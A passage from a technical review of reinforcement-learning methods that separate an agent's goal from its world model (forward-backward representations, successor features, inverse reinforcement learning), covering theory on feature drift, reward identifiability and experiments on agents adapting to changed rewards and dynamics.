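the average of B times the reward over the training data. Multiplying the predicted visits by the rewards and adding them up gives the value of each action:

Q(s, a) = Σ M r ≈ F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ B r = F(s, a, z)·z.

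The agent takes the action with the highest value, without planning or further training. If the goal is to reach a particular state and action, z is the B vector of that pair. Developers can keep the agent away from certain states by subtracting those states' B vectors from z.

F and the policy π_z depend on each other. F has to predict the visits that π_z will produce, but π_z chooses whichever action F rates highest. Each update to F may change the policy, which may make F's predictions wrong again.

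Touati and Ollivier proved that if F and B satisfy both conditions exactly, π_z is optimal for every bounded reward. They also proved that if F·B is off by at most ε on average, the agent loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the agent loses at most 0.3 out of a possible total of 10. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) gives a related bound on the error in the optimal Q-values. How much these bounds help in practice depends on whether training can make ε small for the rewards people care about.

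### How many numbers a goal needs

In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. This is because the table M has as many independent rows as there are pairs, while a product of F and B can have at most d. For a grid with 104 cells and four actions, d would have to be at least 416. For a robot with continuous positions, d would have to be infinite, and no neural network can output infinitely many numbers.

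With a smaller d, z can't represent some rewards. Suppose d = 2 in the maze, and B maps T1 and T2 to (1, 0) and T3 to (0, 1). If the three exits are equally common in the training data, rewards of 20 at T1 and −20 at T2 cancel out, so z is (0, 0). The agent then values every action at 0, although going left and taking T1 is worth 20.

Zheng and colleagues use a reward of this kind to prove that errors can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 leaves z at zero but makes the true value 1,000 times larger, so the error grows too. An unlimited error is less serious than it sounds, because any value error grows when rewards are measured in smaller units. The more serious problem, which Touati and Ollivier had already acknowledged, is that the agent treats a reward that matters as if it were zero.

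Other rewards are only blurred, because a z of limited length must lump different rewards together, as Ollivier (2025) notes in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*. He proved that the best policy for a given z is optimal for the average of all the rewards that share it. In the two-number maze, the reward (0, 20, 5) has the same z as (20, 0, 5) and (10, 10, 5). If the rewards at different exits are independent, the average is 10 at T1, 10 at T2 and 5 at T3. The agent correctly turns left, but at the junction it has no reason to prefer the exit worth 20 to the exit worth nothing. It is in effect pursuing the average reward instead of the more precise one the developers specified.

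These losses may be tolerable. Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 numbers were enough for navigation in their mazes, though this somewhat blurred rewards that were close together. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) found that forward-backward representations performed best overall in a comparison with many versions of successor features.

Di Ventura and colleagues calculated the errors exactly in a four-room grid with 104 cells. As d grew, F·B could match the true visits more closely, but F became harder to learn for all the tasks. The total error was similar for forward-backward representations, universal successor features and generalized policy improvement, though it came from different sources.

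### Learning from one fixed policy

Even with enough numbers, training might not find the right F and B. In ordinary value learning, each update shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates are guaranteed to settle on a single answer. Zheng and colleagues proved that the forward-backward update need not shrink the gap this way, because the policy changes along with the predictions. Training may still converge, but nobody has proved that it does.

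They tested convergence in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, the predicted visits were still off by about 0.04, and the policies differed measurably from the optimal ones.

The alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, predicts the visits of one fixed policy, the one that collected the training data. F no longer takes z as an input, so its predictions don't depend on the goal. The agent then improves on the fixed policy once by choosing the action with the highest F·z. In the three-state environment, all the errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, about 10⁵ times smaller than with the original method. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because predicting one fixed policy is easier than predicting the best policy for every possible goal.

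In the maze, the agent gives up the best exit for some rewards. Suppose the data came from a policy that chose between T1 and T2 at random, so that going left led to each of them half the time. For the reward (0, 20, 5), the agent values left at 10 and right at 5. It goes left and then takes T2, so it finds the 20 that the original agent missed. For the reward (8, 0, 5), it values left at only 4, because it doesn't account for the fact that it would choose the better exit at the junction. It therefore goes right and collects 5 instead of 8.

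Zheng and colleagues report that, across ten sets of simulated control tasks, the one-step method improved average performance by 24 percent on rewards the agent had not trained on. In their results section, they instead give a factor of 1.4, which matches the mean of the ten ratios in their table. The score rose from 246 to 645 on a four-legged robot, but fell from 400 to 379 on a two-legged walker and from 16 to 11 on one of the mazes. The weaker guarantee therefore often did not reduce performance in practice, presumably because the original method's training errors were larger than the loss from improving the policy only once.

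### Training on invented rewards

During the training phase that Touati and Ollivier describe as reward-free, the agent never observes a reward from the environment. But at every training step the algorithm draws a random z, and the agent learns the policy that would be best for the reward z represents. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore call the method "pseudo reward-free", a term they apply to any method that learns from invented rewards unrelated to the agent's later tasks. The term also covers universal successor features. They reserve "reward-free" for methods that learn what happens under given policies without trying to maximise anything. These include the one-step method and learning the successor features of a fixed set of policies.

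Di Ventura and colleagues argue that a method cannot simultaneously be reward-free, guarantee an optimal policy and produce that policy instantly for any new reward. If the predictions don't depend on a reward, the agent has to search through policies for the best one for a new reward. It can skip the search only if training has already paired each reward with its best policy. The one-step method skips the search but doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

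This makes the choice of invented rewards important. In most methods z is equally likely to point in any direction. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, showed that this wastes much of the training. They measured how much the total reward for a random task varies from one policy to another, and proved that on average this variance is

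(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d,

where the λs measure how much policies differ along each direction of the feature space. A robot's body and surroundings limit what it can do, so the sum stays bounded while d grows. With many features, nearly every policy scores about the same on a random task, and the agent learns little about which policies are better.

Bendib and colleagues instead computed each z from a stretch of recorded behaviour, so that the training tasks rewarded things the robot could do. This raised performance on new tasks by an average of 20 percent without changing how the agents learned their features. The rewards used in training thus affect how well an agent pursues a goal someone gives it later, even when all those rewards were made up.

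Developers can remove part of this dependence. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained the features φ to predict the next state from the current state and action, with a penalty that keeps the features from becoming too similar. Training φ this way requires no choice of policies or rewards, and the resulting agents matched or beat those trained with more complicated methods. But the agents still had to learn ψ and a policy for each z, and that stage still depended on the invented rewards.

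### When a missed reward looks like a changed goal

The maze agent that turned right had the correct weights, (0, 20, 5), and failed because of an outdated prediction. This is an error of competence, but an observer who saw only the agent's behaviour could easily mistake it for a change of goal, since an agent that preferred T3 to T2 would also turn right. Inverse reinforcement learning that assumes the agent acts optimally would infer the wrong goal.

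The error could also be harmful. Suppose the developers discover that T1 and T3 are dangerous and change the weights to (−100, 0, −50). The original agent still has ψ(left) = (1, 0, 0), so it values left at −100 and right at −50. It goes right and causes damage scored at −50, when it could have gone left and exited safely through T2. An investigator might conclude that the agent ignored the new weights, although it used them correctly in every calculation.

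Barreto and colleagues' first theorem limits such failures. With exact successor features, the agent does at least as well under the new weights as its old policy would have done. In this case, the old policy would have left by T1 and done damage of 100. The guarantee is weak when the old policy does very badly under the new weights, and it weakens further when the predictions are inexact.

Experiments on the agent can often distinguish the two explanations. If it started at the junction with weights (0, 20, 5), it would choose T2, as its stored objective implies. More practice on the left-hand route, with the weights held fixed, should correct ψ(left) and make the agent turn left from the start as well. If it still turned right after that, outdated predictions would no longer explain its behaviour. Without such practice, the error may last indefinitely, because an agent that always turns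 right never gets the experience that would correct its prediction about turning left.

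## Theory: whether reward weights reveal what the agent wants

The maze agent's features had fixed meanings, one for each exit. In an agent that works from camera images, a neural network computes the features φ, and that network usually keeps training. As it trains, the number in a given position of φ may come to stand for something else. This feature drift can change the agent's goal even if its reward weights w stay the same.

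Suppose an agent uses two features to describe what it can reach, and its reward weights are w = (1, 0). At first, its network gives a coin the features (1, 0) and a wall the features (0, 1). After further training, the network gives the coin (0.6, 0.8) and the wall (0.8, 0.6).

| Stage | Coin's features | Wall's features | w | Reward for coin | Reward for wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
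| After, with the old weights | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| After, with matching weights | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−2.14, 2.86) | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent prefers the wall to the coin, although w has not changed. In the third row, its preferences are the same as at the start, although both weights are very different and one is now negative.

The third row is an instance of a general rule. If training replaces φ with Aφ, where A is an invertible matrix, then replacing w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw leaves every reward as it was:

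(Aφ)·((A⁻¹)ᵀw) = φ·w.

In the example, the rows of A are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The successor features ψ are sums of features, so the same matrix converts them and the Q-values don't change either.

A constant w is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a constant goal. An inspector who compared only the weights would miss the changed goal in the second row and wrongly report a change in the third. Adjusting w also can't correct some kinds of drift. If training gave the coin and the wall identical features, no choice of w could make the agent prefer one to the other.

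### What freezing the features costs

Developers can prevent this by freezing both w and the network that computes φ. The same camera image then always gets the same reward, while the dynamics model can keep learning which actions lead to coins.

However, the reward can never use a distinction the frozen features lack. If the network gives coins and bottle caps the same features, the agent will keep collecting bottle caps, even if its dynamics model learns to tell them apart. Freezing also preserves the network's errors on unfamiliar scenes, which was Byrnes's worry about the film-editing robot.

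Developers could instead let the features change and refit w after each update. They would keep a set of examples labeled with the intended rewards, such as 1 for the coin and 0 for the wall, and solve for the weights that reproduce those rewards. Here the solution is (−2.14, 2.86). With 500 features, they would need at least 500 suitable examples to determine the weights, and the agent's goal could still shift in situations unlike any of the examples.

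### Goals written in an outdated model

Drift in a few features is a mild case of a broader problem, in which the agent replaces the whole model that its goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal is no longer well defined.

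De Blanc rejects two ways of avoiding the crisis. He objects to freezing the model because "an agent with a fixed ontology is not a very powerful agent". He also objects to defining the goal in terms of the agent's raw sensor readings, which keep their format when the model changes, because people care about the world and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

His own proposal is to translate the goal into the new model. For each new state, the agent assigns probabilities to the old states it most resembles, then averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Two models count as similar if the agent can translate a state from one to the other, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as the first model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.

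De Blanc tested this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right end to the old one with near certainty, so the translated goal was still to stand at the right end. It matched the new middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half.

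This was an easy test, because the agent could see when it was at either end of the corridor. If its goal had been the second position from the left, the same translation would have given a utility of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the third, although the third was not part of the original goal. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says the computation would be intractable for large models.

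John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, generalised the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values depend mostly on latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers instead of observing directly. Someone may want a stranger to be happy, not merely look happy, but their model infers happiness from faces and words. The pointers problem is to determine what, if anything, such a variable corresponds to in the world or in another model. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, which corresponds to nothing in the world.

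An AI system that serves a person's values may therefore predict poorly if it uses the person's model of the world, but a better model may not include the things the person values. The same problem would arise for LeCun's immutable cost module whenever the agent's world model improved.

Wentworth is more optimistic about concepts such as trees. Trees recur in many places, and examining one helps to predict others, so a very different mind would probably notice the pattern too. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Suppose Alice and Bob have different models but make the same predictions about two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium. Each model has a latent variable that accounts for everything the two portions have in common. Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers can be worked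 out from either portion alone.

Temperature meets this condition because measuring either portion reveals it. Bob's variable must contain any information the two portions share, so it determines the temperature. The condition is also necessary, because Bob might use the complete state of either portion as his variable, so Alice's variable has to be computable from each portion alone.

De Blanc's temperature goal may thus carry over to quantum physics better than he feared. But the theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions about the gas, whereas an agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts better. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists, so someone would still have to find it. Nobody has shown that the things people most want an AI system to respect, such as consent or wellbeing, meet the condition as neatly as temperature does.

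### How reward shaping hides a goal

An inspector who can't interpret the weights might use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour, but even perfect knowledge of that behaviour leaves many rewards possible. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described one large family of them. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the episode has ended, and define a new reward

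R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. When the agent adds up the discounted rewards along a path, all the Φ terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state. This changes the total for every path from the same start by the same amount, so the best path remains the same.

For example, suppose an agent stands in a hall with two buttons. The left button takes it to a room where leaving gives a reward of 10, and the right button to a room where leaving gives a reward of 4. With γ = 0.9, pressing the left button has a value of 9 and pressing the right button has a value of 3.6. Let Φ be the value of each place, which is 9 for the hall, 10 for the left room and 4 for the right room.

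| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Press the left button | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Press the right button | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 9 = −5.4 |
| Leave the left room | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Leave the right room | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Under the shaped reward, the two routes are worth 0 and −5.4, each 9 less than before, so the agent still presses the left button. But anyone who read the shaped column would think the agent dislikes the right button and doesn't care about the exits.

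The difference matters if an electrician swaps the wires so that each button leads to the other room. Under the original reward, the agent should now press the right button. If it has stored the shaped column as a list of rewards for pressing each button, it will keep pressing the left one and collect 4. If it recalculates the shaping terms from the room it enters, it will switch correctly. The list fails because its values were calculated from the old dynamics. An agent could keep such a list in a component labelled "reward function" without separating its goal from its knowledge of the world.

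### What unlimited data would leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. The behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally rules out the fewest, because its choices don't show how much worse the alternatives were. If an agent instead makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, its behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and one other change, which the paper calls S′-redistribution.

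S′-redistribution shifts reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. Suppose a lever releases a coin half the time and a token otherwise, and each is worth 1. A reward of 101 for the coin and −99 for the token also averages 1, so behaviour in this environment can't reveal which set of rewards the agent has. If the lever instead releases the coin 60 percent of the time, pulling it is still worth 1 under the original rewards but 21 under the second set. If the 101 and −99 were swapped, pulling it would be worth −19.

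Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the dynamics change, a reward can fit all the old data perfectly and still take any chosen value in the new environment. The result holds even for an observer who knows every Q-value exactly, so it applies to undivided agents trained by deep Q-learning. It requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be redistributed across possible next states, although shaping can still mislead an observer, as the button example showed.

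These ambiguities are mostly harmless if the developers only want to compute the best policy for the same environment, since that policy is optimal under nearly all the candidate rewards. They become dangerous when the environment changes, which is when people most want to know an agent's goal. A separated agent has an advantage here because its developers can look up the stored rewards for the coin and the token, as long as they can tell which inputs represent them.

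### Separating a goal from the skill of pursuing it

Inverse reinforcement learning also makes an assumption about how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where the planner p is any procedure, rational or not, that converts a reward R into a policy. The observer knows the policy and tries to infer both p and R.

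An agent's behaviour does not reveal its reward without further assumptions, because every reward is compatible with every policy. Whatever the reward, a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy would explain the behaviour. An agent that always picks up coins may like coins and plan competently, or it may dislike coins and reliably choose whatever it likes least. In general, if a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so does the pair (−p, −R), in which both the reward and the planner's response to it are reversed.

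Scientists usually choose among such alternatives by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. They showed that the reversed pair is only slightly longer than the original, because it adds two minus signs. Some absurd pairs are among the shortest of all, such as a planner that produces the observed policy regardless of its reward, combined with a reward of zero everywhere. They argue that a realistic account of a person is much longer, because it must specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

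The argument against relying on simplicity has gaps. The absurd planner has to contain the whole policy, and the shortest way to write down that policy may be to describe the real planner and the real reward. A strict preference for simplicity can also turn small differences in length into large differences in probability. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But which pair is ten bits shorter may depend on the programming language, and the choice of language is a poor basis for deciding whether someone loves or hates coins.

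Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal for a separated agent, makes one explicitly. The agent would infer a person's utility function from how its world model represents that person, favouring functions that are simple and that the person pursues much better than chance. This would exclude the reversed pair, because a coin hater who collects coins does worse than chance. But the goal would be a function of the world model's internal states. The proposal lists among its weaknesses that those states might divide the world very differently from human concepts, which would make the simplest function a strange one.

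For an artificial planner, the problem is often easier than for a person. The developers wrote the search procedure and can check that it looks for the highest total and not the lowest. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how far this narrows the possibilities. They assume that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the planner, which maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The possible rewards are then exactly

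R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action, λ is the size of the bonus, E averages over the next state, and v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. In a grid with 104 cells and four actions there are 416 rewards to find. The policy supplies 312 independent numbers, three per cell, so 104 remain free.

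Observing the same agent in a second environment can remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues proved that observing an agent under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different dynamics, determines its reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also explains that the two settings must differ enough that two different non-constant choices of v can't lead to the same reward. Rewiring the buttons in the hall provides this kind of evidence, because an agent that cares about the exits will switch buttons, while one that dislikes the right button won't.

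This works only if the agent knows about the rewiring. An agent that hasn't noticed will press the left button out of habit, and an observer who assumes it has noticed will infer the wrong goal. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't rule out the reversed pair either, because (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) in all of them. The observer has to learn about the planner from another source, such as the agent's code. Even the code only partly shows how a planner works if the planner relies on learned value functions.

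### Recovering a reward that survives new dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover a usable reward from a single environment. They call a learned reward disentangled if it yields the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered. The shaped list of button rewards fails this test once the electrician arrives.

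Their method trains two networks against each other. One learns a policy that imitates an expert, and the other learns to tell the expert's steps from the imitator's. The second network scores each step with

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward. Without this structure, the method learns a score for each action based on what the expert would have done, similar to the shaped column in the hall example.

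Fu and colleagues proved that the recovered reward is disentangled from all dynamics if the true reward depends only on the current state, the developers restrict the learned reward in the same way, and the dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Their proof that g equals the true reward up to a constant also requires each action to have only one possible outcome in a given state.

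A robot on a chessboard shows why the links matter. It must move one square up, down, left or right at every step, so it alternates between black and white, and no black square is linked to a white one. With γ = 0.9, an observer could add 0.9 to the reward of every black square and −1 to that of every white square without affecting the robot's choices, because each 0.9 is cancelled by the discounted −1 on the next step. If an engineer later lets the robot stand still, a planner using the inferred reward may stay on a black square to collect the added 0.9 at every step. If the original robot had been able to stand still, all the squares would have been linked and its behaviour would have ruled out this reward.

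The experiments support the theory fairly well. In random environments with 16 states, the restricted method recovered the true reward, and a planner using it acted optimally after the dynamics changed. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random. In a harder test, the algorithm learned from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Training on the recovered reward taught the damaged robot to crawl forwards with a score of 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for reusing the old policy.

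The restriction lowers performance when it doesn't suit the task. On a simulated running cheetah, with no change in dynamics, the restricted version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840, presumably because the true reward there doesn't depend on the state alone. Many goals that people care about also depend on more than the current state. For example, whether it is acceptable for an agent to take a coin depends on how the agent takes it. A reward based only on the current state can't capture this unless the state includes a record of what happened.

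### Recovering beliefs and predicting new choices

Richens and colleagues infer the dynamics from the agent's policy and goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the dynamics. Their theorem assumes that the agent is reasonably competent at every goal up to a certain length, but their experiment suggests that this assumption is stricter than necessary. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered transition probabilities were accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle sequences of n subgoals.

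The method recovers the environment's actual dynamics. An observer who wants to recover the agent's predictions, including its mistakes, has to assume instead that the agent's choices are close to optimal by its own model. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

Each method requires the information that the other is used to infer, so an observer who knows neither the goal nor the dynamics model of an undivided agent can't use either. A goal-conditioned policy has the goal in its input. This seems to solve the problem, but only if the agent actually pursues that goal.

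*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its goal is known to be the patient's recovery. It has correctly learned that, in its training environment, the first treatment works for 40 percent of patients and the second for 60 percent. It then encounters patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level only 40 percent of people have naturally.

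The training data show how people who naturally have that blood pressure respond, but not how the other 60 percent would respond if a drug gave it to them. The AI's model must assume an answer. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that match all the data. In one, the first treatment would work for 20 percent of the new patients and the second for 80 percent, so the AI would choose the second. In the other, the first would work for 80 percent and the second for 40 percent, so the AI would choose the first. Across all the models that fit the data, the second treatment's advantage ranges from −40 to +80 percentage points, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

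Data from several environments narrow the range. It widens if the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed. Bellot and colleagues proved that in this case past behaviour can't rule out any decision. The range also widens if the AI pursues a proxy for recovery that it learned in training. If the proxy indicates health for at least 90 percent of healthy patients, the lower end falls from −40 to −64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, the lower end falls to −100.

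These limits apply to observers who see only behaviour. If the medical AI were a separated agent, its developers could hold blood pressure constant in its dynamics model and read off the predicted success of each treatment. To do this, they would need to know which of the model's learned numbers represents blood pressure, and check after every update that it still does.

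## Experiments on agents that keep learning after a change

Reward weights can lose their meaning and predictions can go out of date, but we can't determine from theory how often this happens or how much harm it does. Researchers have therefore trained agents, changed the reward or the dynamics partway through, and recorded how well the agents recovered. Most of these experiments use successor features, where a change of reward ideally requires only new reward weights w.

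### Simple successor features

An agent that learns from camera images usually has to learn its features φ and its successor features ψ at the same time. ψ at one moment should equal φ plus γ times ψ at the next, but a network can satisfy this rule by giving the same output for every image. With γ = 0.9, for example, it can set φ = 1 and ψ = 10 everywhere, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but these values contain no information about the world.

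Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, prevented this collapse by bringing in the reward. Their method, SimpleSF, trains the agent to reduce two errors:

L_w = ½ (R − φ(s′)·w)²

L_ψ = ½ (R + γ max ψ(s′, a′, w)·w − ψ(s, a, w)·w)²

Here R is the observed reward, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Minimizing L_w adjusts only the reward weights w so that φ·w predicts the reward. Minimizing L_ψ adjusts φ and ψ so that ψ·w matches the observed reward plus the estimated value of what follows. Constant outputs no longer work, because rewards differ from state to state.

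This remedy weakens the separation between predictions and goals. In principle ψ should hold only predictions about the world, but SimpleSF trains it on a target that contains the reward and gives it w as an input. L_ψ also depends only on the total ψ·w, not on the separate entries of ψ. Suppose w = (1, 1) and the true successor features of an action are (3, 1). The wrong answer (0, 4) gives the same total of 4, so L_ψ is the same for both. If w later changed to (1, 0), an agent that had learned the wrong answer would value the action at 0 instead of 3.

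Chua and colleagues give a proof that minimising their two errors also produces true successor features. The example shows that this can't hold for a single fixed w, so the result must depend on something more, such as training with many different weights. Their experimental evidence is more convincing. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the exact successor representation of a small grid from ψ, and it was accurate with both overhead and first-person images. SimpleSF's ψ therefore contained much information about the dynamics, although a separate network may extract information that the agent doesn't use.

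In the main tests, agents learned two tasks in turn and then repeated both. Each task lasted a million steps in 10-by-10 grids and five million in Four Rooms, a simulated 3D building. In Four Rooms, reaching a green box earned +1 and a yellow box −1, and then the two rewards swapped. Over five seeds (runs with different random starting points), SimpleSF matched or beat a deep Q-network (DQN) and several other ways of learning successor features. It also adapted better when a simulated cheetah that had learned to run forwards had to run backwards. In a version of Four Rooms with slippery floors, which replaced at least 30 percent of the agent's actions with random ones, the other successor-feature methods failed to learn the second task.

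Some of the methods that did worse than SimpleSF used features trained to reconstruct the camera image or taken from a fixed random network. These features depend less on the reward than SimpleSF's do, so separating dynamics from reward more completely was not an advantage in these tests.

### Keeping the reward out of the predictions

McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, tested a stricter design. They supplied the features themselves, trained ψ only on the agent's movements, and fitted w to recent rewards by ordinary regression. The agent had to predict the return from taking the fastest route to each of four goals in a small maze. Some goals gave a constant reward, while others gave one that was noisy or drifted over time. Averaged over 30 runs, the separated learner tracked these returns better than a learner that estimated values directly.

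The most informative comparison involved replay, in which an agent stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. Replay made the undivided learner worse, because its records contained outdated rewards, but it improved the separated learner. That learner used the records only to improve ψ, and the maze had not changed. Advocates of separation hope for this result, in which an agent learns from old data without bringing back old rewards.

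McLeod and colleagues also proved that if ψ is exact, the average error in the values is at most the average error in the rewards divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, an average reward error of 0.1 can cause an average value error of up to 1. Even within this bound, the errors can be large. When the features made ordinary corridor cells look slightly like a goal, the agent predicted small false rewards all along the route, which added up and made the separated learner do worse than the undivided one. The researchers designed the features in their main tests to avoid this.

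The maze experiment avoids the problem of policy dependence because each prediction was about a fixed route. The agent never had to find a new best route when a reward changed, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the agent would choose well after such a change.

### Fast and slow successor features

Changes in dynamics are harder for successor features because they make ψ itself out of date. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) studied gradual changes of this kind in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*. In their version of Four Rooms, the probability of slipping rose and fell between 0 and 0.45 while the rewards for the green and yellow boxes periodically swapped. Each task lasted five million frames, and the agents went through the pair twice. In the physics simulator MuJoCo, four bodies were trained for two million steps to walk or run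 forwards while their mass changed every ten episodes. The reward for moving forwards stayed the same.

Agents in such conditions face a trade-off. If they change too slowly, they can't adapt, and if they change too quickly, they lose skills they will soon need again. Chua, Precup and Richards addressed this with synaptic consolidation, a method based on a model of memory in the brain. The agent keeps several copies of the parameters that compute ψ. Ordinary training changes only the fastest copy, and each copy then moves slightly towards its neighbours:

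θₖ ← θₖ + ηₖ [ gₖ₋₁,ₖ (θₖ₋₁ − θₖ) + gₖ,ₖ₊₁ (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) ],

where θₖ is the kth copy of the parameters, and η and g determine how quickly it moves. These rates shrink along the chain.

Suppose a parameter is 0 in every copy and a few unusual episodes push it to 1 in the fastest copy. If that copy moves a tenth of the way towards its neighbour at each step, its value falls to 0.9 and then further, while the slower copies barely change. If training keeps pushing the parameter towards 1, the slower copies gradually follow and then help to hold it there. The chain filters out brief disturbances but preserves lasting changes. Versions with six or nine extra copies generally learned better than versions with three.

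The researchers compared this method with two others meant to make agents more adaptable: resetting the network's last layer and regularly resetting its least useful units. They also tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered earlier. Over five seeds, the methods that preserved old knowledge did better than the resets, and regularly resetting units failed completely on the humanoid body. Applying synaptic consolidation to successor features instead of Q-values gave the best results in the main tests. Undivided agents with larger networks did not catch up, so the extra parameters alone probably don't explain the advantage.

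Resets presumably did badly because conditions changed gradually and often returned to ones the agent had met before. A humanoid that had learned to walk while heavy would soon be heavy again, so erasing that skill was wasteful.

The reward swaps in Four Rooms suggest why ψ might be better to preserve than Q-values. A route to the green box might be worth 0.8 in one task and −0.8 in the other. Slow copies of the Q-values would drift towards an average of 0, which is wrong in both tasks, whereas the prediction that the route ends at the green box is right in both. But SimpleSF, which these agents were based on, lets the reward influence ψ, so this can be only part of the explanation.

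It also can't explain the MuJoCo results, where the reward never changed. There the advantage depended on how the mass varied:

| Change in mass | Consolidating ψ compared with consolidating Q-values |
|---|---|
| Large, roughly periodic | Better on all four bodies |
| Small, roughly periodic | Worse |
| Large, not periodic | Better on the cheetah and the walker, worse on the quadruped and the humanoid |
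| Large, random drift | Similar |

Chua and colleagues suggest that successor features help less when the changes are harder to predict. Agents that used successor features without consolidation also learned poorly on the quadruped and the humanoid, so separating the predictions from the reward was not enough by itself.

In the MuJoCo experiments, the reward weights w could typically change only slightly during training, which matters to anyone who hopes to read a goal from them. The researchers found that a low learning rate for w generally helped, and they used 10⁻⁸ for the walker and the humanoid and 10⁻⁹ for the quadruped. The agent updated w every ten steps, or about 200,000 times in all. The training algorithm typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so each of the humanoid's reward weights could shift by only about 0.002 over the whole run.

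The weights therefore stayed close to their starting values, while the agent learned to walk from the rewards in ψ's training target. L_w could do little to make φ·w predict the reward, because it can change only w. The agent worked much like an ordinary Q-learner with a nearly fixed last layer. Inspecting w would probably have revealed almost nothing about what the humanoid was trying to do, even though w was labelled "reward weights" and was very stable.

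### Spectral successor features

SimpleSF's predictions depend on the reward partly because they describe a policy that changes when the reward does. In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) removed this source of dependence by having the agent predict what would happen under one fixed reference policy, which moves at random in their experiments. The agent then takes the action with the highest value under that policy, as in one-step forward-backward learning.

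They also avoided having to learn ψ. Their features have a special property: one step of the random walk multiplies the expected value of feature i by a constant λᵢ. (Such features are called eigenvectors of the table of transition probabilities.) The discounted sum of future features is then

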